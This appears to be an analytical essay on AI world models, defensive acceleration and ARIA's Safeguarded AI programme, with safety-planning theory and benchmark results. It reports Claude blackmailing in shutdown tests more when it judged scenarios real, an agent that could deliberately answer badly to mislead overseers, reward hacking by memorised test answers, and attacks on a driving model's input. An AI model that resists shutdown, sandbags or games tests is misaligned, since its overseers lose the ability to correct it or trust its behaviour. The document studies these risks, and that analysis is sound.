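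LeCun is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, according to Brown University (2026). AMI Labs still describes world models as a way for "agentic systems" to predict the consequences of their actions and plan, "subject to safety guardrails". Its intended uses include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, one of its vice-presidents, declined to discuss products and said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

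Nvidia has gone further in turning a predictor into a controller. The base version of its Cosmos model predicts video, while Tran describes a version with additional training, Cosmos Policy, that outputs motor commands for robots. Nvidia now offers the open Cosmos 3 as a common foundation for many kinds of robot. Each kind still needs its own training run, but it needs fewer demonstrations than training from scratch would. This directly supports the incentive argument, because Nvidia itself took the step from prediction to action and made it easier for others.

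Tran reports that Google DeepMind placed SIMA 2, an agent trained on commercial video games, in scenes generated by its world model, Genie 3. The agent could find its way around and complete tasks in worlds it had never seen. Tran infers that world models could one day give agents unlimited places to practise.

World Labs is a more mixed case. Its *Atlas* (2026), which introduced the company's newest model in September, lists three purposes: rendering imagined worlds for creative users, simulating the real one, and helping robots plan actions. The published comparisons cover only the first two. Atlas won between 75 and 94 per cent of human raters' votes against each of five video models at following a camera path, and it reconstructed scenes more accurately than specialized systems. Neither result measures whether a robot plans better with it. Still, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train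 Robots* (2026) calls progress in robotics the "north star goal" once spatial intelligence becomes physical.

The chipmaker AMD completed its $8.2 billion purchase of World Labs in November, and Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). World Labs (2026) promised "widely accessible open models" when it agreed to the sale.

These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but weaker evidence that the robots will work, since a company seeking customers or investors has reason to promise that they will. The companies also sell to robot makers and industry, so their documents can't show what would happen to a model that a safety organization built as a checking tool and didn't share.

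### Military and security uses

Armed forces have an unusually strong reason to attach planners to world models, because people are often too slow or too far away to direct a machine in combat. In their brief, Zhang and colleagues argue that world models could lower the cost of capable autonomous systems and so help entrants with fewer resources gain a military advantage. Co-author Amy Zegart argues in a Stanford HAI interview, *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), that non-state groups could also make up for some of their inexperience by testing weapons and tactics in synthetic environments. Neither the brief nor the interview gives cost figures. The brief discloses that the institute has received money from Nvidia and Google.

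Tran gives more detail on how the advantage might arise. The table sets her three cases beside the claim about cost.

| Claimed effect | How a world model would help | What supports the claim now |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes need fewer physical tests | One general model does work that now takes separate, classified simulators and decades of test data | Expectation; Tran thinks real tests would still be necessary |
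| Drones fly without satellite navigation | The drone works out its position from its own sensors | Jamming in Ukraine is well established; the remedy is an expectation |
| Attackers cause chosen physical damage in industrial plants | A model trained on process data replaces some inside knowledge of the target | Past attacks took rare expertise and sometimes years; the shortcut is an expectation |
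| Capable autonomous systems become cheaper | Robots need fewer demonstrations and less practice in the real world | Some evidence from civilian robots; no military cost data |

Attacks on industrial plants are the closest case to that of the saboteur on the electricity network. Tran argues that the hard part of such an attack is understanding the system well enough to cause a particular effect, not gaining access to it. An accurate network model supplies that understanding. She first writes that world models "may narrow this gap" and then, more firmly, that they substantially reduce the need for data from the real system, but she cites no attack that used one.

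Her own evidence on today's general-purpose models suggests a slower timetable. In one analysis of models for driving and robotics, cars changed course for no physical reason and objects passed through barriers, and no model averaged above 3 out of 4 on the researchers' safety criteria. A separate test of video models found essentially no correlation between how realistic their output looked and how well it obeyed physics. A weapons designer who relied on such a model could get convincing pictures of a missile that wouldn't fly. These results are less relevant to narrow simulators of power networks, which don't have to learn physics from video.

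Relying on a world model also gives an agent a new weakness, because attackers can corrupt the model's input. Tran describes an experiment, published in February 2026, in which researchers altered the spatial data given to a driving model so that vehicles appeared or vanished in its output. Evaluators judged up to 55 per cent of the targeted attacks successful. Training on the corrupted videos reduced planning performance by roughly 20 per cent. This kind of weakness could let defenders attack a hostile drone or let a hostile power attack a utility's controller.

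Tran also worries about loss of control, because an agent with a better model of reality might be better at telling tests from real situations. Good behaviour in a test would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. When Anthropic tested language models in scenarios where they faced shutdown, its model Claude used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the cases it classified as real and 6.5 per cent of those it classified as tests. These agents worked only with text, so extending the result to physical systems is Tran's conjecture.

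The claim that world models will help poorer actors is also in tension with the scarcity of the data needed to build them. Zhang and colleagues identify records of what real machines did and what happened next as the scarcest ingredient, and they expect a few large firms to control most of these records. Tran likewise argues that no amount of computing power can replace operating data from a jet engine or a chemical plant. A small state or a militant group would therefore struggle to build a good model itself. World models would help such actors mainly if a firm that had the data sold, released or lost a finished model, so the strength of the military argument against a particular project depends heavily on who ends up with a copy.

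## The view that prediction will arrive anyway, so checking tools should be sped up

Nvidia, Google DeepMind, World Labs and AMI Labs are all developing world models, and none of them is likely to stop because a safety organization declines to join. If such companies will soon have accurate models anyway, a safety project that builds on these models adds little danger. It may add a lot of protection if it speeds up work on tools for checking what AI agents do, which companies have less reason to build. People who hold this view can accept that better prediction strengthens agents, but they think one more project makes little difference to when that happens.

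### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the best-known general version of this argument in 2023. He was replying to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster progress in all technology. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, Buterin agreed that technology is often great for humanity but thought AI could be an exception. He also didn't want governments to take control of AI to protect people from it.

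His alternative is "d/acc", short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). It means speeding up technology while favouring the kinds that help people defend themselves over the kinds that help them cause harm. The differential part is close to Bostrom's principle, and "decentralized and democratic" adds a condition about who controls the protection. A checking tool that any electricity company can download and inspect meets this condition, but a secret government laboratory that checks everyone's agents does not, even if its checks are just as good.

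Buterin's examples range from fortifications and vaccine platforms to defences against informational threats, and in a 2024 interview he rejected slowing or pausing AI (Wiblin and Harris, 2024, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*). By January 2025 he was also proposing restraints. Bitcoinist quotes him as writing that "we can't just accelerate the good", since superintelligent AI might be only five years away. According to Coinlive, he proposed legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism built into industrial hardware. This is a substantial concession, because defence takes time to spread, and speeding it up may not be enough if the danger arrives very quickly.

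In May 2026 Buterin applied the idea to software. Inabinet (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, reports that he expects AI-assisted formal verification to become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

### Counting the months

A simple reckoning compares how far a project brings forward the protective use of a technology with how far it brings forward the dangerous use:

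net benefit = (months of earlier protection × harm prevented per month) − (months of earlier danger × harm added per month)

Suppose a non-profit wants to build free tools for checking the software that controls electricity networks. All the numbers are illustrative. Without the project, it will take 12 months for attackers to get AI agents that can plan blackouts, and 30 months for electricity companies to get usable checking tools. The agents cause expected damage of £10 million a month, and the tools prevent £4 million of it. The project would deliver the tools in 18 months, but its published work would also help AI developers slightly, so attackers would get their agents a month earlier.

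| Scenario | Protection earlier by | Danger earlier by | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies would have built the attack capability anyway | 12 months | 1 month | £48m − £10m = +£38m |
| They would not have built it so soon | 12 months | 6 months | £48m − £60m = −£12m |
| They would have, but electricity companies install the tools slowly | 2 months | 1 month | £8m − £10m = −£2m |

If the tools arrive 12 months early, the project does net harm when it brings the danger forward by more than 4.8 months. The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the dangerous capability would have arrived at almost the same time without the project. The last row shows that slow adoption can also reverse the result, even if that assumption is correct.

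The formula simplifies by treating every month as equally valuable. If the tools arrived before the attack agents existed, the first months of protection would prevent accidents but no attacks. The formula also works badly for a catastrophe from which nobody could recover, because having protection in place before the first serious attempt then matters most. In every row of the table, the attack agents arrive before the tools, so the project would do nothing to stop a catastrophe that happened as soon as the agents appeared.

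This reasoning also causes a problem when many groups use it. Suppose ten groups could each publish the last piece that attack agents need. Each can truthfully say that another group would publish it within a month, so each counts only one month of danger against itself. But if all ten held back, the agents might be years away. A group that can't influence the other nine is right to count the danger this way, but a regulator that could influence all ten should use a different baseline.

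### ARIA's plan in 2024

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has had to make this kind of judgement when spending public money. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple (also known as davidad), proposed in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) to build a gatekeeper for powerful AI agents and demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid.

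He hoped the demonstration would change how rival AI developers behaved. In his model, each developer chooses whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He assumed people currently expected this route to need 30 years of research and to earn 3 per cent of the profits of unconstrained AI, which would make cooperation unattractive to everyone. A successful programme might change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. The choice would then become a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best option if the others cooperate too.

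The programme had three parts, and Dalrymple set a different release rule for each. The first part, theory and tools, covered a mathematical language for world models and safety specifications, and software to check proofs about them. Researchers would do this work in public, with open-source code, open-access papers and no patents unless the holder promised not to use them aggressively. Dalrymple wanted the tools to spread quickly. He also wanted rival developers to be able to check proof certificates from one another's AI systems, which would have been harder if many different owners held rights to the tools.

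The machine-learning part was to be secret. Its researchers would adapt frontier models, the most capable ones available, to help experts build formal world models, reason consistently about those models, verify that a plan was safe, and train controllers that could pass verification. Dalrymple expected success to "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents. For example, part of the world-modelling work was to extract data from spreadsheets and engineering drawings and turn them into a working model. An electricity company could use software that did this, but so could a saboteur who had stolen the company's files.

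Staff would therefore have to sign strict confidentiality agreements and protect both the trained models and most of the concrete ideas behind their algorithms. The organization could release some results after a careful review, but at first its outputs "must not proliferate irreversibly". The third part, applications, had no special rule, so teams could own and sell what they built.

ARIA spent more than a year looking for a suitable host for the secret work. When it began the search in August 2024, it planned to have several groups spend about four months developing proposals, then give one of them the main grant (ARIA, 2024). Bengio, then the programme's scientific director, was to support the work. In June 2025, the final call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a single British non-profit. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities as direct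 hosts because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, and a board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity.

The call asked applicants to forecast how their results would improve over two years, taking into account their own work and general progress in AI. A team that answered honestly would have had to estimate how much of that improvement would have happened without its work.

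### The cancellation

Shortly before applications closed on 1 October 2025, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple explained the decision on 28 November in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he had predicted, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities that the secret organization was meant to develop "to come online soon by default".

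By this reckoning, the secret organization would have brought its protective uses forward by a few months at most. Dalrymple did not withdraw his warning about misuse. But if companies were about to sell similar capabilities, keeping one British non-profit's version secret would not have prevented much misuse.

ARIA later dropped the second round of applications in physical infrastructure too. In April 2025 it was funding nine teams in this area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had relied on a hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI (AI with both harmless and harmful applications) openly available, and events had falsified it. ARIA had imagined a secure facility that would contain powerful AI and release only narrower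 applications with proofs of safety. Such a facility is much less valuable if anyone can get powerful AI elsewhere.

### From gatekeepers to resilience

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from before its launch, then became director, and Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million into the open tools. That is more than the £14.2 million ARIA had planned to spend on the toolkit's software and interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Ammann also judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on "societal resilience", which means making the systems people depend on harder to damage.

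A gatekeeper restrains only agents whose operators have installed it, and a saboteur would not install one. But a firewall with a proof of correctness can protect a power station from everyone's agents, without any agreement between their developers.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million funding call for software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and they use the last week to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

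Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish all specifications and proofs, because outsiders can't trust a proof they can't inspect. The tools remain open by default. Before the new organization existed, ARIA stopped funding the work it had once called dangerous and put the money into tools it had always intended to publish. It did not release the work it had stopped funding.

Ammann's case for defence in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* rests on the difference between finding flaws and proving that there are none. She writes that better bug-finding models help attackers and defenders about equally. Defenders then have to repair and update systems that may be old or unable to stop running, and attackers can use the delay. ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has already found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A proof, by contrast,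 can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. An American defence programme used such proofs to protect the flight software of a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

ARIA estimates that a robust solution would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. Cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds in total, and ARIA counts the 30 to 40 per cent of that cost that does not depend on phishing, other deception or a compromised supplier. But this is the value of solving the whole problem. To estimate the programme's own contribution, ARIA would need to know how much sooner its projects make part of the solution available and how many organizations install it.

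The turn to cybersecurity also makes the programme weaker evidence about world models. ARIA argues that defenders can have the advantage in purely digital attacks because the possible behaviour of code is bounded and engineers can, in principle, describe all of it. They can prove that a firewall rejects unauthorized messages without predicting what would happen to the city if it failed. But the programme's toolkit still includes languages for writing world models, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on them, such as the University of Bristol's Event Structures as World Models. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

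### How much has arrived by default

Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for proof-writing. Before AI, researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, which has only 9,300 lines of code. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which ordinary language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in one verification language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in Lean.

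Larger projects soon followed. Lean (2026) describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a programming language for financial contracts. He finished in 27 working days and estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies.

By September 2026 OpenAI could use Lean to check the proof from one of its own mathematics papers, which was 166 pages long, in 17 hours. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours. His estimate is rough because it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. It also counts hours of human labour, whereas the 17 hours are elapsed time. Even if his estimate is off by a factor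 of ten, AI companies have developed this capability without ARIA's secret organization.

The evidence is much weaker for physical world models. None of these achievements required a model to predict what a real power network, factory or crowd would do. Tran and Zhang and colleagues point out that building such a model takes operating data that few organizations hold, and getting better at proofs does not supply that data. A project that builds on proof-writing AI can therefore claim with some confidence that the capability was coming anyway. That claim is harder to justify for a project that assembles the first accurate model of a national grid from confidential records, because the project may be creating the scarce part itself.

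Checking tools might also arrive anyway. Willison (2025) discusses computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will make formal verification mainstream, because AI-written code needs stronger checks and language models make the difficult verification tools easier to use. If companies will provide these tools anyway, ARIA's programme brings protection forward by fewer months, and the reasoning that ended its machine-learning work would also count against its toolkit.

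The best reply is that companies are likely to leave some of the protective work undone. A firm can sell a model that writes proofs without helping a water company decide what it needs to prove. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more and more on specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. ARIA is funding interfaces to help people examine them, and research on how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable. These are more convincing uses of public money than another proof-writing model.

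### The toolkit as training material

ARIA wants frontier AI companies to train their models with its tools, which is the most contentious part of its new plan. Dalrymple says these companies are eager for new, challenging tasks, and that examples such as verifying a firewall could be invaluable to them. ARIA will open-source the toolkit so that they can use it to improve their models' formal reasoning.

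Dalrymple argues that both sides gain, and calls this a "win-win". First, training with a proof checker gives a model better feedback than training with ordinary tests. If a programmer tests a sorting program on 100 lists, a model can earn full marks by storing the 100 answers. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. A proof has to cover every possible list, so storing answers doesn't work. Second, models that become better at writing proofs make ARIA's tools more useful, because the tools can then help people verify larger systems.

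This argument is somewhat stronger because very capable AI is hard to supervise. In an addendum about a mathematical result from an OpenAI model, the Stanford essay *Asking the Right Question* (2026) warns that informal expert review will not keep up as models' arguments become superhuman. With a formal proof, people only have to check that the proven statement is the one they meant. Companies that trained their models to provide such proofs would make those models easier to oversee.

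The obvious objection is that ARIA would be helping companies build more capable AI. A model that learns to break a long proof into steps, keep track of constraints and recover from dead ends may also become better at planning, including when the plan is harmful. The tools could also help attackers directly. The 2024 thesis called for software that returns a counterexample when a proof fails. If someone tried to prove that no two switches can black out a city, and the claim was false, the software would return a pair of switches that can. An electricity company could use that result to fit an interlock, but a saboteur with a model of the network could use it to choose a target. Proof favours defenders only once they have finished the proof and installed the verified system. Until then, attackers may be able to exploit the flaws it reveals, as they can with bug-finding tools.

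Dalrymple's two claims also conflict, because ARIA's tasks can't be invaluable to the companies if formal reasoning will improve by default. If the tasks are invaluable, they will make the capability arrive sooner, and ARIA should count the lost time as a harm. He doesn't estimate the size of either effect. He could consistently make a more modest claim, that companies already have plenty of mathematics and code to train on, so the toolkit would barely change the overall pace but would direct more of their effort towards software that people can verify. This seems plausible to me for proof-writing in 2026, but it is still a guess about how skills transfer between kinds of task.

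A company could test Dalrymple's case by training two copies of a model, one on ARIA's tasks and the other on the same amount of ordinary programming. Evaluators would then compare how well each copy writes verified software, finds exploitable flaws and plans attacks in a simulation. If the ARIA-trained copy is better only at writing verified software, his case is strong. If its attacks improve just as much, ARIA could keep the proof checker open and stop supplying the training tasks.

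Training at this scale would also reward the model for exploiting any flaw that lets a false proof past the checker, and ARIA expects AI-driven proof search to find any such flaw. For this reason, ARIA includes proof checkers among the software it wants teams to verify. Even a perfect checker only checks whether a program meets its specification, so if the specification for a firewall leaves out one type of message, a model can receive full reward for a firewall that lets attackers in.

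## How far accuracy in a world model becomes planning ability

Dalrymple's critics worry that training a model on proofs would also make it better at planning. Researchers have studied in detail the closely related question of how much an agent's planning improves when its world model becomes more accurate. The improvement depends on how far ahead the agent plans and where the model's remaining errors are.

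### The planning loop

A planner repeats a short cycle. It proposes several courses of action, uses the world model to predict the result of each, scores the predictions against a goal, and carries out the best plan or just its first step. Then it observes what actually happened and starts again from there. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, a benchmark for visual world models, write the choice as

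m* = argmax S(A⁽ᵐ⁾, O⁽ᵐ⁾)

where A⁽ᵐ⁾ is the m-th candidate plan, O⁽ᵐ⁾ is what the model predicts the agent would observe, S is the score, and m* is the number of the winning plan.

Suppose one of the four 50 MW lines to the city is out of service and demand is about to rise to 165 MW. The operator's score is the spare capacity on each line, and a saboteur's score is the same figure with the sign reversed.

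| Proposed action | Predicted load per line | Operator's score | Saboteur's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 55 MW | −5 | +5 |
| Reconnect the fourth line | 41.25 MW | +8.75 | −8.75 |
| Start a 30 MW generator in the city | 45 MW | +5 | −5 |
| Open another switch | 82.5 MW | −32.5 | +32.5 |

An operator who reconnects a line and a saboteur who opens another switch rely on the same predictions, so changing the goal doesn't require retraining the model.

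Robots already plan this way. In *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly at Meta gave a robot arm a photograph of the desired result. The system converts images into lists of numbers, then searches for the actions that minimize

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here s is the arm's position, z is the current camera image, P is the model's prediction after T actions, z_g is the goal photograph, and E is the total difference between the prediction and that photograph. To move a cup, the arm uses three goal photographs in turn: the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination, and the cup in place. The goal changes twice during the run, while the model stays the same.

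Repeating the loop makes planning tolerant of errors. In one test, the action the model rated best was about half as large as the correct one but pointed in the right direction, so the arm could make up the difference in later steps. In the reaching tests, the arm always came within 4 cm of its goal.

### How errors grow with the length of a plan

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, bounds the error in a model's estimate of a plan's value. A plan's value is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps.

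Suppose a plan earns 1 point for every hour that the city has power. At each step the model puts at most a fraction e of the probability on the wrong next states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate the original result. If the model knows the rewards exactly, it becomes

error in value ≤ γ × e × H²

The horizon H appears squared because the model can make a wrong prediction at each of roughly H steps, and each one can affect all the remaining reward, which is worth up to H. The effect of errors in predicted rewards grows only in proportion to H, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes them as less severe.

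Lobel and Parr also prove a tighter bound. The original lemma in effect lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than 100 per cent. Their version keeps track of how much probability is still in the right place. For a one-step error of 1 per cent, the two bounds are:

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Original bound on the error | Tighter bound |
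|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 hours | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The tighter bound can't be improved, because some cases reach it exactly. In one, a network never fails, but the model gives it a 1 per cent chance each hour of a permanent blackout. Over 100 hours, the true value is 100 and the model's estimate is about 50. Missing a real 1 per cent hazard produces an equally large error, and this is the error that would lead a gatekeeper to approve a dangerous plan.

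An agent that uses the model to choose its plan can lose twice as much, because the model may undervalue the best plan and overvalue the one the agent picks. At 100 hours, a 1 per cent error therefore allows a loss of up to about 99 points, which leaves almost no guarantee of how good the chosen plan is. Cutting the error to 0.1 per cent reduces the greatest possible loss to about 18 points.

The original bound is roughly e × H as a share of the highest possible value, so cutting the model's error to a tenth lets it support plans about ten times as long with the same guarantee. This is the closest the theory comes to converting accuracy into planning ability. But the bound describes the worst case, and an agent that keeps correcting its plan may do much better.

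Where the errors occur matters as well as how large they are. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the plan would visit in the model. A grid model could be badly wrong about networks with three lines down and still be useful to an operator whose plans never lead to that situation. The survey gives another version, whose bound also grows with the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data.

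Most grid data comes from operators who were trying to prevent blackouts, so a model trained on it may be better at keeping the power on than at finding ways to cut it off. This gives some protection against saboteurs, but the same gap in the data affects a gatekeeper that has to judge a dangerous plan. Better mathematics won't close the gap. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, since the bound is already tight, progress must come from changing what developers train models to get right.

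### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

The simulation lemma shows how accuracy in a world model supports planning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result in the opposite direction. If an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outsider can reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices alone.

The method is to give the agent either-or goals. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a switch jams. She asks the agent to bring about either at most three jams in ten attempts or more than three. The agent's first action commits it to one of these results, and a competent agent commits to the likelier one. She then repeats the request with other numbers in place of three. From the number at which the agent's choice flips, she can estimate how likely a jam is.

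Theorem 1 limits the error in this reconstruction:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and P̂ is the reconstructed value. The goal depth, n, is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can pursue in sequence. The failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best.

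For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n = 11 and 0.07 when n = 101. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.22 when its goals are deep enough (n = 101).

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state, its choices are not random, and it has at least two actions. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. This last condition rules out irreversible events, which include many of the disasters that a gatekeeper exists to prevent. Santiago Cifuentes has since extended the result to partly observed environments, according to *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

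Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal for every goal concerning the next state, whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. A controller with goals only about the next state may not need a world model.

The test of the method used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and agents trained on records of random behaviour. Longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. The environment was tiny, but the result suggests that the method doesn't depend on near-perfect agents.

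The theorem implies that a safety group can't keep capable agents from having a world model by withholding its own, because agents must learn one to become capable. It also implies that nobody can count on a general agent remaining ignorant of how the world works. Richens and colleagues see an opportunity for overseers to extract a model from an agent and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would improve as the agent did.

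The method works only if the agent tries to achieve every goal it receives. An agent that deliberately chose badly whenever a question touched on dangerous outcomes would give the overseers a misleading model where they needed a good one. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan.

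### Experiments with agents that plan

An accurate world model is not enough for good planning. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the game, yet programs took decades to beat the best players because there are so many lines of play to search. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much planning ability a given model provides.

MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, learned its own model of Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and planned with it. The model had to predict only the rewards, good moves and likely winner that the search needed, and didn't have to reproduce the board. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer, another DeepMind system, was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. When the researchers blocked different training signals, they found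 that Dreamer's ability to act well depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, a task that involves no goal, and much less on rewards.

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and the agent then practised only inside that model. Finding a diamond takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In 1,000 games of real Minecraft, each an hour long, the agent found a diamond in 0.7 per cent and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 per cent. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained to imitate the same players made the pickaxe in 11 per cent.

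The success rate for diamonds is low, but no earlier agent had found any without practising in the game itself. Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model directly by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model.

Their other finding bears on who can build such models. When they supplied the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, and video alone for the rest, the model still gained at least 85 per cent of the accuracy it gained from the full set of actions. V-JEPA 2 similarly learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The Stanford policy brief called records of machines' actions the scarcest ingredient, and these results suggest that developers need less of it than one might expect.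 However, this helps only where plenty of video exists, and there is little of places such as the inside of a jet engine.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to its training. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded demonstrations, and with a version of Nvidia's Cosmos video model adapted for the same planning loop. They tested Cosmos in only one of the laboratories. Each robot had ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

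| Task | Octo | Cosmos (one laboratory) | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 0% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 65% |

Speed explains part of the difference from Cosmos. V-JEPA 2 predicts a compact summary of each image instead of the image itself. It took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took four minutes to consider a tenth as many candidates. The system also had limits. The researchers moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked, and placing an object required the intermediate photographs. Without them, the system would have to plan further ahead, where predictions get worse and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

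*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports the most direct evidence that learning to predict makes computer-use agents better at acting. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to predict what a computer would return after an action. During training, the model made one prediction at a time and used no tools. They then tested it as an agent without further training.

| Benchmark | Before prediction training | After |
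|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday office tasks) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

Scores also rose on Claw-Eval and BFCL v4, two benchmarks unlike anything in the prediction training, so the model had learned something general. The researchers also checked the model's forecasts of what would happen next as it reasoned through Terminal-Bench tasks. These were correct 69.9 per cent of the time before the training and 78.3 per cent after it. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages. Before the training, the model was wrong about the order in which the server checks recipients and routes mail, and it ran out of time. After the training, it got the order right and changed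 the correct setting.

The experiment compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so some of the gain may come from general practice at reasoning. Even so, a team that trains a language model only to forecast, perhaps for a gatekeeper, should expect it to become a better agent too. Giving an agent another model's forecasts seems to help less reliably, as in the earlier study of computer-use agents that already had tutorials.

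### Where better predictions don't produce better plans

In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured how much a world model helps an agent by testing the same agent with different world models and with none. When the task was to identify a partly hidden object, an agent based on a vision-language model succeeded 50 per cent of the time alone and 55 to 65 per cent with a world model. On robot-arm tasks, the best world model raised the same kind of agent's success rate only from 44.5 to 46.5 per cent, and most of the off-the-shelf video models made no difference or slightly reduced it. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of predicting contact and the precise motion of objects.

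Weak agents gained the most. A simple rule-based agent that had to find a place from a photograph succeeded 2 per cent of the time without a world model and up to 23 per cent with one. A weaker controller for the robot arm went from 24 to 45 per cent. If this pattern holds elsewhere, releasing a good world model would help unskilled users more than experts, who already have other ways to plan.

How realistic the predicted images looked was a poor guide to success. Controllability, meaning that the predicted view changed in the way the action should have changed it, mattered more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, after further training on records of actions and their results, reached 61 per cent on the hidden-object task, while an off-the-shelf model with 14 billion parameters and attractive output reached 58 per cent. There are exceptions, such as the commercial video generator that had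 the best score, 65 per cent, despite taking its instructions only as text.

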